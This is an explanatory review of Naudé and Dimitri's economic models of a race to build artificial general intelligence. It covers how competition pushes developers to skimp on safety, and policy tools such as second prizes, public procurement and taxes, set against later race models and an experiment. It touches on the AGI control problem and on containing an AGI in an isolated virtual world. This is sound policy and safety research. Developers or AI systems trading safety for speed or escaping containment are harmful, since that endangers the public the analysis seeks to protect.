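# Naudé and Dimitri on public procurement, prizes and taxes in the race to artificial general intelligence

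## The AGI race and the question the paper set out to answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans do, and an AGI race is a competition between firms, government laboratories or inventors to build it first. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) modelled such a race as a contest in which every team pays to compete and at most one wins, and asked what a government could do to make the outcome safer. Their answer draws on ordinary economic policy: prizes, public purchasing, taxes and patent law. They often use "arms race" to mean the competition to invent an AGI, not a build-up of weapons.

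Wim Naudé is professor of the economics of innovation, trade and development at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, according to his IZA profile. Nicola Dimitri has been a full professor of economics at the University of Siena since 2003 and works on game theory, auctions and procurement. His university page also lists consulting for CONSIP, the Italian state's central purchasing body, and for two Dutch ministries on the design of tenders. That experience probably explains why public purchasing features so prominently in a paper about AGI.

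Naudé and Dimitri first released the paper in August 2018 as a discussion paper of IZA, a labour-economics institute then in Bonn, and the same month as a working paper of UNU-MERIT, a United Nations University institute in Maastricht. The journal *AI & Society* published a revised version online in April 2019 and in print in 2020. According to the 2018 abstract, the possibility of a prize for intermediate results raises both the quality of research and the chance that somebody builds an AGI. The journal's abstract includes only the second effect, which matters for the policy argument because Naudé and Dimitri say it makes public control more urgent.

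Naudé and Dimitri later reworked the model with the economist Thomas Gries in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests* (Naudé, Gries and Dimitri, 2024), a chapter of a Cambridge University Press book. By then their tone had changed. The 2018 abstract had called an unfriendly AGI an existential threat to humanity. In *An Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post introducing the book, Gries, Naudé and Dimitri (2024) warned of "unrealistic anxiety about AGI" and wrote that AI will not lead to human extinction. The chapter still treats a race as likely to produce an AGI that is worse for human safety, so there is still a case for steering the race, but the stakes are lower.

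### Why a race would be dangerous

Naudé and Dimitri argue that whichever firm or government laboratory builds the first AGI may gain a technology that dominates every other, and may be able to stop rivals from building a second. They also point out that about two-thirds of GDP in advanced economies goes to labour, so an AI that made labour much more productive would earn its owner a great deal. Teams that expect the winner to take everything have a strong reason to finish first, and they can save time by skimping on safety.

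A poor-quality system is only one possible bad outcome. A malevolent group might win and use its AGI against others, or a selfish one might keep the benefits for itself. The winner might also build an AGI that seems friendly without making sure that it is.

The two economists group these dangers under two problems defined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The control problem is how to build AI that behaves as its makers intended. The political problem is how to get the people or institutions that hold such AI to use it for the common good. Solving one does not solve the other, since a perfectly obedient AGI could serve a dictator. Naudé and Dimitri illustrate the control problem with an example from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI whose goal is to prevent all harm to humans might stop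 people from crossing the street because every crossing carries a small risk.

Bostrom explains why close competition makes control harder. Suppose a control method needs six months of work after the rest of the AI functions. A team with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but a team with a month's lead would have to let someone less careful finish first. The same problem arises if safety reduces performance, for example if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The larger the number of capable competitors, the more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

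The effect of competition on the political problem is less clear. Naudé and Dimitri write that a race may worsen both problems, but Bostrom expects a tighter race to make one developer less likely to become strong enough to monopolise the benefits. One of the stated motives for founding OpenAI was to spread AI widely so that no small group holds it alone. A policy that reduces the number of competitors may therefore help with control but also concentrate power. Naudé and Dimitri do not weigh these two effects against each other in their 2018 paper.

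### Contests in which everybody pays

All-pay auctions and contests are standard economic models for competitions of this kind. Kang and Unwin (2020), in *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits*, describe an all-pay auction as one in which every party forfeits something for bidding, most commonly its whole bid. In an all-pay contest, every entrant bears its costs whether or not it wins the prize. In the version that Naudé and Dimitri use, higher spending raises a team's chance of winning but does not guarantee victory.

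Suppose, for example, that two election candidates each value a seat at €100,000, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of total campaign spending. If both spend €25,000, each has an even chance of winning, worth €50,000, and so gains €25,000 on average. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A candidate who raised their spending to €35,000 would win 58% of the time but gain only about €23,300 on average, and one who cut it to €15,000 would gain €22,500 on average.

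An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. If both candidates spent only €5,000, the odds would be the same and each would expect to gain €45,000. But either could then raise their own expected gain to about €60,000 by spending about €17,000 instead, so the low spending would not last without a rule to enforce it.

### The model behind the paper

Teams in an AGI race can improve their chances of winning by cutting back on safety as well as by spending money. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2013 as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and in 2016 in *AI & Society*. Naudé and Dimitri start from their results.

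The race has n teams, each with a capability c drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.1 scores 0.4 and beats a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6, which scores 0.3. The winner's AI then has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

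A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much capability counts toward the ranking. Skimping on safety barely improves a team's rank when µ is large, but it almost entirely determines the ranking when µ is close to zero, and in that case no team takes any precautions in equilibrium.

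The level of safety teams choose depends on what they know, and Armstrong and colleagues consider three conditions. In the first, no team knows any capability, including its own, so all teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety slightly gains some chance of winning, but adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. These two effects balance at s = µ/(en), with a ceiling of 1, so doubling the number of teams halves any safety level below the ceiling. In 2013, the three researchers thought this condition was close to real life because organisations had a fair idea of their own resources but did not know how hard AI would be.

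With private information, each team knows only its own capability. A team of capability x chooses a level of precaution s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions and more risk.

When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up must set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and beyond some point winning is not worth the added risk. The leader can therefore hold a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the level of enmity between teams, without losing first place. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is four in five. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate this rule and apply it to a proposal that AI firms commit to donating much of any extremely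 large profits.

Armstrong and colleagues plot the resulting disaster risks for two and for five teams. The percentages below come from evaluating their formulas at full enmity (e = 1) and two values of µ.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 4 | 5 teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
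| Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Naudé and Dimitri conclude from this work that adding teams can increase risk and that risk falls when capability counts for more. The table shows both patterns. It also shows that teams behave most safely when they know least, a result that surprised the model's inventors.

The first lesson has an exception, because extra teams make the race safer when information is private and µ is high enough. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the formulas give a disaster risk of 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as the number of teams grows. Armstrong and colleagues therefore write that fewer teams produce better outcomes "in most situations". This qualification is missing from the later paper's summary, in which avoiding disaster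 "depends crucially" on reducing the number of teams.

Naudé and Dimitri also change the second lesson somewhat, saying that more capable teams will be less inclined to take risks. But if every team's c rose by the same amount, every score would rise equally and nobody's incentives would change. In the model, the risk falls when teams differ more in capability, relative to the advantage a team can get by dropping its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues doubted that policy could do much about this, since the technology largely determines it, and suggested steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little return. They had more hope of reducing enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects and trust between groups. Their formulas support this, since with five teams, no information and µ = 1, halving enmity lowers the risk from 80% to 60%, and with two teams it removes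 the risk altogether.

### What a government could do

Encouraging teams to merge or to trust one another is sensible advice, but it does not specify what a finance ministry or a purchasing agency should do. Naudé and Dimitri addressed this gap by asking how a government can change the number of teams in the race, or the incentives of those that stay in it.

To answer this question, Naudé and Dimitri changed what the teams decide. In the earlier model, capability is given and teams choose their level of safety. In the new one, teams choose how much to invest in research and development, and safety is not a variable. Bova and colleagues remark that Naudé and Dimitri "do not discuss safety", which is true of the equations, but the surrounding prose does discuss it. The claim that fewer teams would make AGI safer therefore depends on the earlier model and is subject to the same exception.

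The new model implies that only the most competitive teams will enter a winner-takes-all race. In *‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, a short column on their results, Naudé and Dimitri call this a positive conclusion because the control problem becomes harder as more teams compete. The result also makes teams' incentives a more important target for policy than the number of teams. In a popular account that UNU-MERIT republished, Naudé reasoned that if few teams will compete anyway, reducing their number further is not the most urgent task, and that those few could still compete fiercely enough to neglect safety.

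An outright ban on AGI research seemed infeasible to Naudé and Dimitri, and they proposed four other measures. The government could offer a second prize for advanced AI that falls short of AGI. It could use public procurement of innovation, ordering a product that does not yet exist and writing safety requirements into the contract. It could announce a tax on the winner that rises with the danger of the winning system. It could also amend patent law so that a firm could not enlarge its prize further by patenting each invention its AGI makes.

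## How the model decides which teams race and how much they spend

All four measures work by changing what a team can expect to gain from research, so their effects depend on how teams decide whether to race and how much to spend. In Naudé and Dimitri's basic model, two teams decide simultaneously. The first AGI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and nothing to the loser, so all costs are expressed as fractions of the prize's value.

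### A team's chance of winning

Suppose team i buys xᵢ units of research at a cost of cᵢ each, and its rival buys xⱼ units. Team i then builds the first AGI with probability

pᵢ = aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

The number aᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the highest chance of success that the team's technology and know-how allow. The number bᵢ, zero or more, measures how difficult the research is for that team. If bᵢ is zero and the rival stays out, even the smallest investment gives the team a chance of aᵢ. If bᵢ is positive, the team's chance stays below aᵢ even when the rival stays out. The two teams' chances can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that nobody builds an AGI.

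For example, suppose both teams pay 0.05 per unit and face a difficulty of 2, with a = 0.4 for team 1 and a = 0.3 for team 2. These figures and the calculations based on them do not come from the paper. If each team bought 2 units, team 1 would have a 13% chance of winning and team 2 a 10% chance, leaving a 77% chance of no AGI.

### Spending until no profit is left

Naudé and Dimitri first assume success-maximising teams, which seek the highest chance of winning provided they expect at least to break even. More research always raises a team's chance. A team therefore keeps buying until its expected winnings only just cover its costs:

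aᵢxᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ) = cᵢxᵢ

Dividing both sides by xᵢ and rearranging gives xᵢ = aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ − xⱼ. Naudé and Dimitri call aᵢ/cᵢ − bᵢ, which depends only on the team itself, the team's competition coefficient, ρᵢ. The team's best response is to buy ρᵢ − xⱼ units, or nothing if the rival buys ρᵢ or more. So ρᵢ is the largest amount of the two teams' combined research at which team i still breaks even.

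In the example, ρ is 0.4/0.05 − 2 = 6 for team 1 and 0.3/0.05 − 2 = 4 for team 2. Suppose team 2 starts by buying 4 units. Team 1 responds with 2, which brings the total to 6. Team 2 now expects a loss and cuts back to 2, so team 1 raises its purchase to 4. Team 2 then can't break even at any level, so it drops out, and team 1 goes up to 6. Neither team can now do better by changing its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Team 1 builds an AGI with probability 0.4 × 6/8 = 0.30, its research costs 0.30, and its expected profit is zero.

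The paper's general result, Proposition 1, is that the team with the higher ρ buys exactly ρ units and the other buys none, as long as the higher ρ is positive. If neither is positive, nobody races. If the two are equal, any division of ρ between the teams is an equilibrium. A corollary extends this to any number of teams, with those tied for the highest ρ sharing the research and everyone else staying out.

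Naudé and Dimitri conclude from this result, and from the difficulty of building AGI, that the number of teams will probably never be very large. But the result implies that only one team races unless there is an exact tie, in which case it sets no limit on the number. A hundred equal teams could then divide the research among them.

Difficulty also has little effect on the result. In the example, the coefficients are 8 and 6 when b = 0 for both teams, and 1 and −1 when b = 7, and only team 1 races in either case. A common rise in difficulty reduces how much research the leader buys and, once b reaches 8, stops the race, but it never changes a race with many teams into a race with few.

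### Teams that want a profit

A profit-maximising team stops much earlier because it buys another unit only if that unit adds more to its expected winnings than it costs. Without a rival, team 1 would buy √(a₁b₁/c₁) − b₁ units, which is 2 in the example.

Proposition 2 covers the case in which the stronger team (team 1) seeks profit and the weaker one (team 2) still seeks success. The weaker team stays out if the amount the stronger team would buy without a rival is at least as large as the weaker team's ρ. In the example, that amount is 2 and ρ is 4, so team 2 enters. In equilibrium, team 1 buys 1.5 units and team 2 buys 2.5, and the weaker team is more likely to win, with a 12.5% chance compared with the stronger team's 10%.

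Naudé and Dimitri contradict themselves about this effect. Before presenting the model, they write that there will be more competitors if the strongest firm pursues success instead of profit. In their conclusion, they correctly write that there will be fewer.

Naudé and Dimitri do not work out what happens when both teams seek profit. If the same profit condition applies to each, the teams would buy about 1.9 and 0.9 units, so both would race. The table shows all four combinations of goals.

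| Team 1 seeks | Team 2 seeks | Units bought by team 1 | Units bought by team 2 | Chance of an AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Success | 6 | 0 | 30% |
| Success | Profit | 6 | 0 | 30% |
| Profit | Success | 1.5 | 2.5 | 22.5% |
| Profit | Profit | 1.9 | 0.9 | 21.6% |

The single-racer result therefore requires the stronger team to be willing to give up all its expected profit for a better chance of being first. A government laboratory or a founder with a mission may be willing to do this, but a company that answers to shareholders seems unlikely to.

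With profit-seeking teams, the number of racers can also be large. If ten teams were all identical to team 1, each would buy about 0.54 units and expect a small profit. An eleventh such team could still enter profitably, because the model has no fixed cost of entry. In practice, the price of a large computing cluster may limit the number of teams more than anything in the model does.

The outcome also depends on the order of moves. If a profit-seeking team 1 could commit to its spending before a success-seeking team 2 decided, it would buy 4 units, just enough to keep team 2 out, and would expect a profit of about 0.067 instead of 0.025. When the teams choose simultaneously, team 1 cannot credibly threaten to buy 4 units, because it would want to cut back to 2 once team 2 had left.

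### The forecast of half a dozen teams

Naudé and Dimitri estimated that "half a dozen or so" teams could seriously compete for AGI. They cited US patent applications in fields such as machine learning, where Amazon, IBM and Google dominated. They acknowledged that this count left out Chinese firms such as Tencent and Alibaba, but thought the total would still be no more than about six.

A rough comparison for late 2026 is the group of companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement of September 2026. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lists them as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Excluding Nvidia, which is primarily a chip company, leaves five developers, though Gan's calculations assume three companies at the frontier. All six signatories are American, so a world total would be higher.

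The estimate of how many teams would race has held up fairly well, but the patent data were a poor guide to which firms they would be. Google is the only one of the three leading patent applicants now in the race. Anthropic and xAI did not exist when the paper came out, and OpenAI existed but was not among the three.

The presence of five developers of unequal strength racing at the same time also gives little support to Proposition 1, in which only one team races. It looks more like the version of the model in which teams seek profit.

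### From fewer teams to a safer AGI

No team in Naudé and Dimitri's model chooses a level of safety, so they borrow the claim that fewer teams means more safety from Armstrong and colleagues. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, some team always wins, and the only open question is how dangerous the winner's AI will be. But in Naudé and Dimitri's model, the number of teams also affects whether anyone wins. In the example, the chance of an AGI is 21.6% with two profit-seeking teams and 30% with a single success-seeking team. The single team's AGI would therefore have to be more than 28% less likely to cause a disaster for the overall risk to be lower.

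A team racing alone still faces competitive pressure, because a success-seeking team 2 would enter if team 1 bought fewer than 4 units. Team 1 could move up to a third of its research budget into safety without attracting a rival. But moving the full third would lower its chance of winning from 30% to 26.7%, so a team that cares only about that chance would not do it.

Later models include the missing choice between speed and safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have firms divide scarce resources between the two. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, and an AGI is more likely to be catastrophic once it arrives. This result supports the step that Naudé and Dimitri borrowed,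 but it holds the industry's total resources constant, whereas total research in Naudé and Dimitri's model depends on which teams race. In their example, total research rises from 2.8 units to 6 when a single success-seeking team replaces two profit-seeking ones.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, by contrast, a team that stays out gets zero, and no team races at an expected loss.

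In the 2026 model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers can spend more on both safety and capability. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The researchers also see merit in a public AGI project that puts safety before speed. Having fewer teams with more money each could thus work well, but only if the teams choose to spend some of that money on safety.

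Gan varies the number of labs in another way. Each lab keeps its own computing power when a rival joins, and the share it devotes to safety stays at 5%, so the danger comes from faster development, which leaves less time for safety research to accumulate. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change matters more than the percentages.

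Labs race harder as the industry grows for two reasons. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, and that share shrinks as more labs enter. Each new lab is also another rival from which the existing labs can win the prize. Labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the maximum, when there are four or five.

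These figures assume that adding a lab creates no extra danger if every lab keeps the same pace. If each lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

Other models give different answers. In *Competitively irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that additional competitors make everyone less reckless. Polborn and two other economists also built the model in which fragmentation raises risk, so the results differ because the races work differently. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms release AI systems whose safety is uncertain. Competition can push firms to release too early, but it can also make them hold back to learn from a rival's experience.

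Even with the number of teams fixed at two, they can end up either racing or holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment in response to each other, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. They compare racing at full speed with "pacing", in which a leader pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. Of these two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger of getting ahead of safety is low. Both are equilibria when the danger is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high.

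Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams took the fewest risks when they knew least. The results probably differ because those teams chose once and could not react to what they later learned.

### An experiment with two competitors

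*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 338 people recruited online behaved in a race of this kind. Each person played a company against one opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

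Unsafe choices put a player's earnings at risk only if that player won the race. The winner's chance of losing everything was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and neither held. People in the 90% group played unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The findings that give the paper its title came from exploratory analysis done after the results were known.

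The clearest of these is about the rival's last move. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when first-round choices were left out (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move against a safe rival, the estimated effect of a lead was to raise the odds slightly.

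Competitive pressure may not explain all the unsafe play. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more per round whatever the rival did, so some players may simply have wanted the extra points. The risk fell only on the player who took it, while an AGI disaster would harm others too. Fernández Domingos and Han never varied the number of competitors, so their results cannot show whether a third competitor would have made the players more or less careful.

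## Second prizes and public procurement

The second prize that Naudé and Dimitri propose would reward a team whose research falls short of AGI. Part of this prize may exist without government involvement, because a losing firm's research can still have commercial value. For example, companies already earn revenue from chatbots and coding tools they develop on the way to AGI.

### How a second prize changes spending

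The second prize, for reaching only an intermediate result, is worth α, a fraction of the value of an AGI. The formula for a team's chance of reaching only this result is the same as for its chance of building an AGI, but with a replaced by d, where d ≥ a. A team that builds an AGI receives the AGI's value, set at 1, and no second prize. Unlike the AGI, the second prize can be won by both teams.

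A team's expected winnings are then

(aᵢ + αdᵢ)xᵢ / (bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

Each team therefore decides how much to spend as before, but with a + αd in place of a. The competition coefficient rises to (a + αd)/c − b, and the team with the highest coefficient still races alone if all teams seek success.

Suppose the two success-seeking teams of the running example face a prize worth 0.2, with d = 0.5 for both. Team 1's coefficient rises from 6 to 8 and team 2's from 4 to 6. Team 1 buys 8 units instead of 6, and the chance of an AGI rises from 0.30 to 0.4 × 8/10 = 0.32.

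The paper's formula for this chance, equation 16, gives 0.40 because it uses a + αd where it needs a. A prize makes research more rewarding but doesn't improve the team's technology, so a still limits the chance of an AGI. The 0.40 is the team's expected winnings, of which 0.32 comes from the AGI and 0.08 from the second prize. In this example the error makes the prize's effect look five times as large as it is. It also leads Naudé and Dimitri to write that an AGI can be more likely than the intermediate result alone. This cannot happen with the correct formula, since d is never below a.

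The prize still makes an AGI more likely, as Naudé and Dimitri conclude, as long as it doesn't change which team races. If d were 0.7 for team 2 and the prize were worth 0.6, the coefficients would be 12 for team 1 and 12.4 for team 2. Team 2 would then race in place of team 1, and the chance of an AGI would fall from 30% to about 26%. Naudé and Dimitri do not consider that a government could, in principle, use a large prize to favour a team that is good at useful AI but less likely to build an AGI.

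### Whether a prize limits the number of teams

Naudé and Dimitri describe the effect of a prize in two different ways. In their policy discussion, they write that it will reduce the number of teams that can afford to take part, raise investment, or both. In their literature review and conclusion, they write that it increases the number of competitors.

Proposition 1 supports neither answer, since it implies that only one team races, with or without a prize. At most, a prize can start a race that would not otherwise happen. If the difficulty b were 9 for both teams, neither would race without the prize of 0.2, but team 1 would buy one unit if the prize were offered.

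When teams seek profit, a prize can draw in weaker competitors. If the example had a third team, with a = 0.2 and the same cost, difficulty and d as the others, it would stay out without a prize and only just enter with one.

| All teams seek | Second prize | Units bought by team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Chance of an AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | None | 6 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Success | 0.2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 32% |
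| Profit | None | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 21.6% |
| Profit | 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 23.9% |

The third team's research is negligible here, but a larger prize would increase it. If more teams mean more danger, as Naudé and Dimitri believe, the prize works against their aim in the case that looks most like the real industry.

The prize would reduce how much even a team racing alone could spend on safety. Team 2 would enter if team 1 bought fewer than 6 of its 8 units, so team 1 could move only a quarter of its research budget into safety, compared with a third without the prize.

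Naudé and Dimitri favor a second prize, although they warn that it makes public control more urgent. They hope it will lead the few serious teams to put more money into a friendly AGI of good quality. But their model represents only the amount of research. An extra unit of research helps a reckless team as much as a careful one, so any gain in safety has to come from conditions the government attaches to the money.

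### Procurement as a way to deliver the prize

Public procurement of innovation would let a government set such conditions, because a public buyer could pay only for a system that met them.

Naudé and Dimitri draw the constraints from the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguished internal constraints from external ones. Internal constraints are part of the AI's own design, such as ethical values, limited autonomy or a lack of goals of its own. External constraints govern its relations with people. A buyer might favour systems that help workers over systems that replace them, or ask developers to build an AGI first in a virtual world with no direct contact with the real one. Chalmers thought such isolation might be impossible. Naudé and Dimitri also recommend value-sensitive design, in which engineers consider human values throughout a technology's development.

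Naudé and Dimitri would also use procurement to pay for complementary inventions, especially technologies that raise human intelligence or join it with AI, such as brain implants and uploading minds to computers. This proposal is speculative and has little connection to their model, in which teams can buy only one kind of research.

Naudé and Dimitri's strongest argument for procurement is that it could coordinate the search for an AGI and so avoid excessive competition. They describe AGI as a public good that one successful effort can supply to the whole world, and conclude that a coalition of governments, such as the EU, should lead its development. They acknowledge that this would amount to nationalising AGI, but argue that it could reduce misuse and stop a private monopoly from keeping the profits. The public-good argument fits poorly with their starting point that the first owner of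 an AGI could dominate everyone else, because the whole world would then benefit only if the owner chose to share it. A European project would also leave American and Chinese teams free to continue.

### Two European procedures

The paper on the AGI race mentions two EU procedures for buying things that do not yet exist, but gives little detail on how they work. *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2021) explains them more fully and applies them to the narrower AI systems of the time.

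Pre-commercial procurement pays for research and development only. The European Commission's *Pre-commercial Procurement* (2007) gives a model procedure, which public buyers may adapt. The buyer typically begins by consulting the market about its need, and then invites firms to compete in three phases:

1. **Solution exploration.** Several firms propose designs.
2. **Prototyping.** The buyer evaluates the designs, and the firms with the best ones build prototypes.
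3. **Test series.** The buyer selects again, and the remaining firms make a small number of first products to test in practice. At least two firms should remain until the end of this phase.

A buyer that wants the product in quantity then holds a separate tender. Firms that took no part in the research can bid, in case one of them has developed something better in the meantime.

The firms usually keep the intellectual property and charge less for their research in return. The buyer can ask for a free licence for its own use and require the firms to license the technology to others on fair market terms. Naudé and Dimitri suggest that a public body might instead pay to keep the rights to some AI systems, so that it can control how they spread and how their makers update them. This would be a significant exception for a dangerous system, since the firm would normally keep those rights.

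The EU (2014) created the innovation partnership in a directive on public procurement. The partnership combines development and purchase in one procedure, so the buyer can then order the resulting product from a partner without a new tender.

| | Pre-commercial procurement | Innovation partnership |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Research and development, up to a small test series | Research, development and purchase |
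| Number of firms | At least two until the last phase | One or several |
| How the buyer steers | Evaluation and selection after each phase | Intermediate targets, payment in instalments, and the option to drop partners after each phase |
| Final purchase | Separate tender, open to other firms | From a partner that meets the agreed performance and maximum cost |

Neither procedure does much to stop a race. Pre-commercial procurement deliberately keeps rivals in competition, and the Commission encourages the publication of results so that more firms can use them. This makes sense for hospital equipment, where buyers want a choice of suppliers, but in an AGI race it could help more teams catch up with the leader.

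In an innovation partnership, whose collaborative side Naudé and Dimitri emphasise, the buyer collaborates with each firm separately. Under the directive, several partners conduct separate research, and the buyer needs a partner's agreement to pass its confidential information to another. The procedure's main attraction for AI seems to be that a government could use the intermediate targets to require safety tests, and could end a contract if a firm failed them. According to Licata (2025), in *Transformative Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, public bodies have made little use of the procedure so far, although it would let them check an AI system before they committed to buying it.

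### A model in which firms choose their ethics

The 2021 paper also models a single firm that decides how much to spend on an AI project and how ethical to make the result. The decision about ethics is similar to a decision about safety, which the AGI race model doesn't include.

Without government support, the firm spends C on research and earns revenue R if the project succeeds. Each extra euro of spending raises the chance of success by less than the one before. Suppose that R is €10 million and the chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − exp(−C/10)), with C in millions of euros (these figures are not from the paper). The first euro then returns only about 50 cents on average, and later euros return even less, so the firm does not start.

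The government now offers a contract. The firm proposes an ethics level e, which costs c per unit, and wins funding with probability θ(e). This probability is zero at e = 0 and approaches 1 as e rises. A funded firm receives p if the project succeeds and a smaller sum q if it fails, and it keeps its intellectual property and its revenue. A firm that does not win funding drops the project and spends nothing. Expected profit is

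θ(e) × [π(C + ce) × (R + p − q) + q − C − ce]

where π is the chance of success.

If the government pays €30 million for success and nothing for failure, success is worth €40 million to the firm in total. The first euro the firm spends now returns about €2. At a given level of ethics, the firm spends about €6.9 million, has a 25% chance of success, and expects a profit of about €3.1 million once it has won the contract. The contract makes a project profitable that nobody would otherwise start, and the government can refuse to fund a firm that ignores ethics.

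The weakness is in the term π(C + ce), where a euro spent on ethics contributes exactly as much to technical success as a euro spent on research, so safety does not slow the firm down. For any total budget, moving money from research to ethics improves the firm's chance of funding and leaves its chance of success unchanged. The firm would do best to spend everything on ethics and nothing on ordinary research. Naudé and Dimitri do not notice this, and write that the firm must weigh a better chance of funding against higher costs.

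A more realistic version would count only C towards success. The firm would then face a real choice, and the payment for failure would matter more than the paper suggests. Naudé and Dimitri find that only the difference between p and q affects how much the firm invests. But raising both payments equally makes the contract more valuable, so a firm would accept a higher level of ethics to win it. A government that wants safer AI may have good reason to pay for honest failures.

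The model also doesn't include a race. Naudé and Dimitri describe the firm as competing with others for funding, but its chance of funding depends only on its own ethics level, and no rival can reach the market first while the firm is being careful. This second model has something like a safety choice, which their first model lacks, but only the first includes competition. In *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion*, a chapter of their later book, Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) again use a simple model to argue that procurement can reward ethical AI.

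This approach depends on whether the government can measure e. The 2021 paper recommends that buyers require full documentation and use outside auditors, rewards for people who find safety problems, and red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its flaws. Buyers would have to keep checking after the purchase, because an AI system that keeps learning may not stay within its original limits.

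### Evidence from procurement in practice

Naudé and Dimitri support their case with a study of Germany, which in 2009 allowed public buyers to include innovation among the criteria for choosing a supplier. Czarnitzki, Hünermund and Moshgbar (2018), in *Public procurement as policy instrument for innovation*, analysed 3,410 German firms from 2010 to 2012. In their baseline estimate, contracts with innovation criteria raised the share of a firm's turnover that came from new products and services by 8.7 percentage points. They calculated that this added €13 billion to sales of new products and services in 2012.

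The extra sales came mainly from products that were new to the firm but not to the market. The effect on products new to the market was not statistically significant, and *Public Procurement of Innovation* (2020), the journal version of the study, reports the same result. Naudé and Dimitri cite the €13 billion but not this limitation. Czarnitzki and colleagues had expected it because public buyers often lack the technical knowledge to judge radically new ideas, and because an official may suffer personally if a risky purchase fails while others benefit if it succeeds.

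The German study is also indirect evidence for pre-commercial procurement, which Czarnitzki and colleagues treat as a different instrument because the government buys research, not a finished product. They did not measure whether the new products were safer or more ethical.

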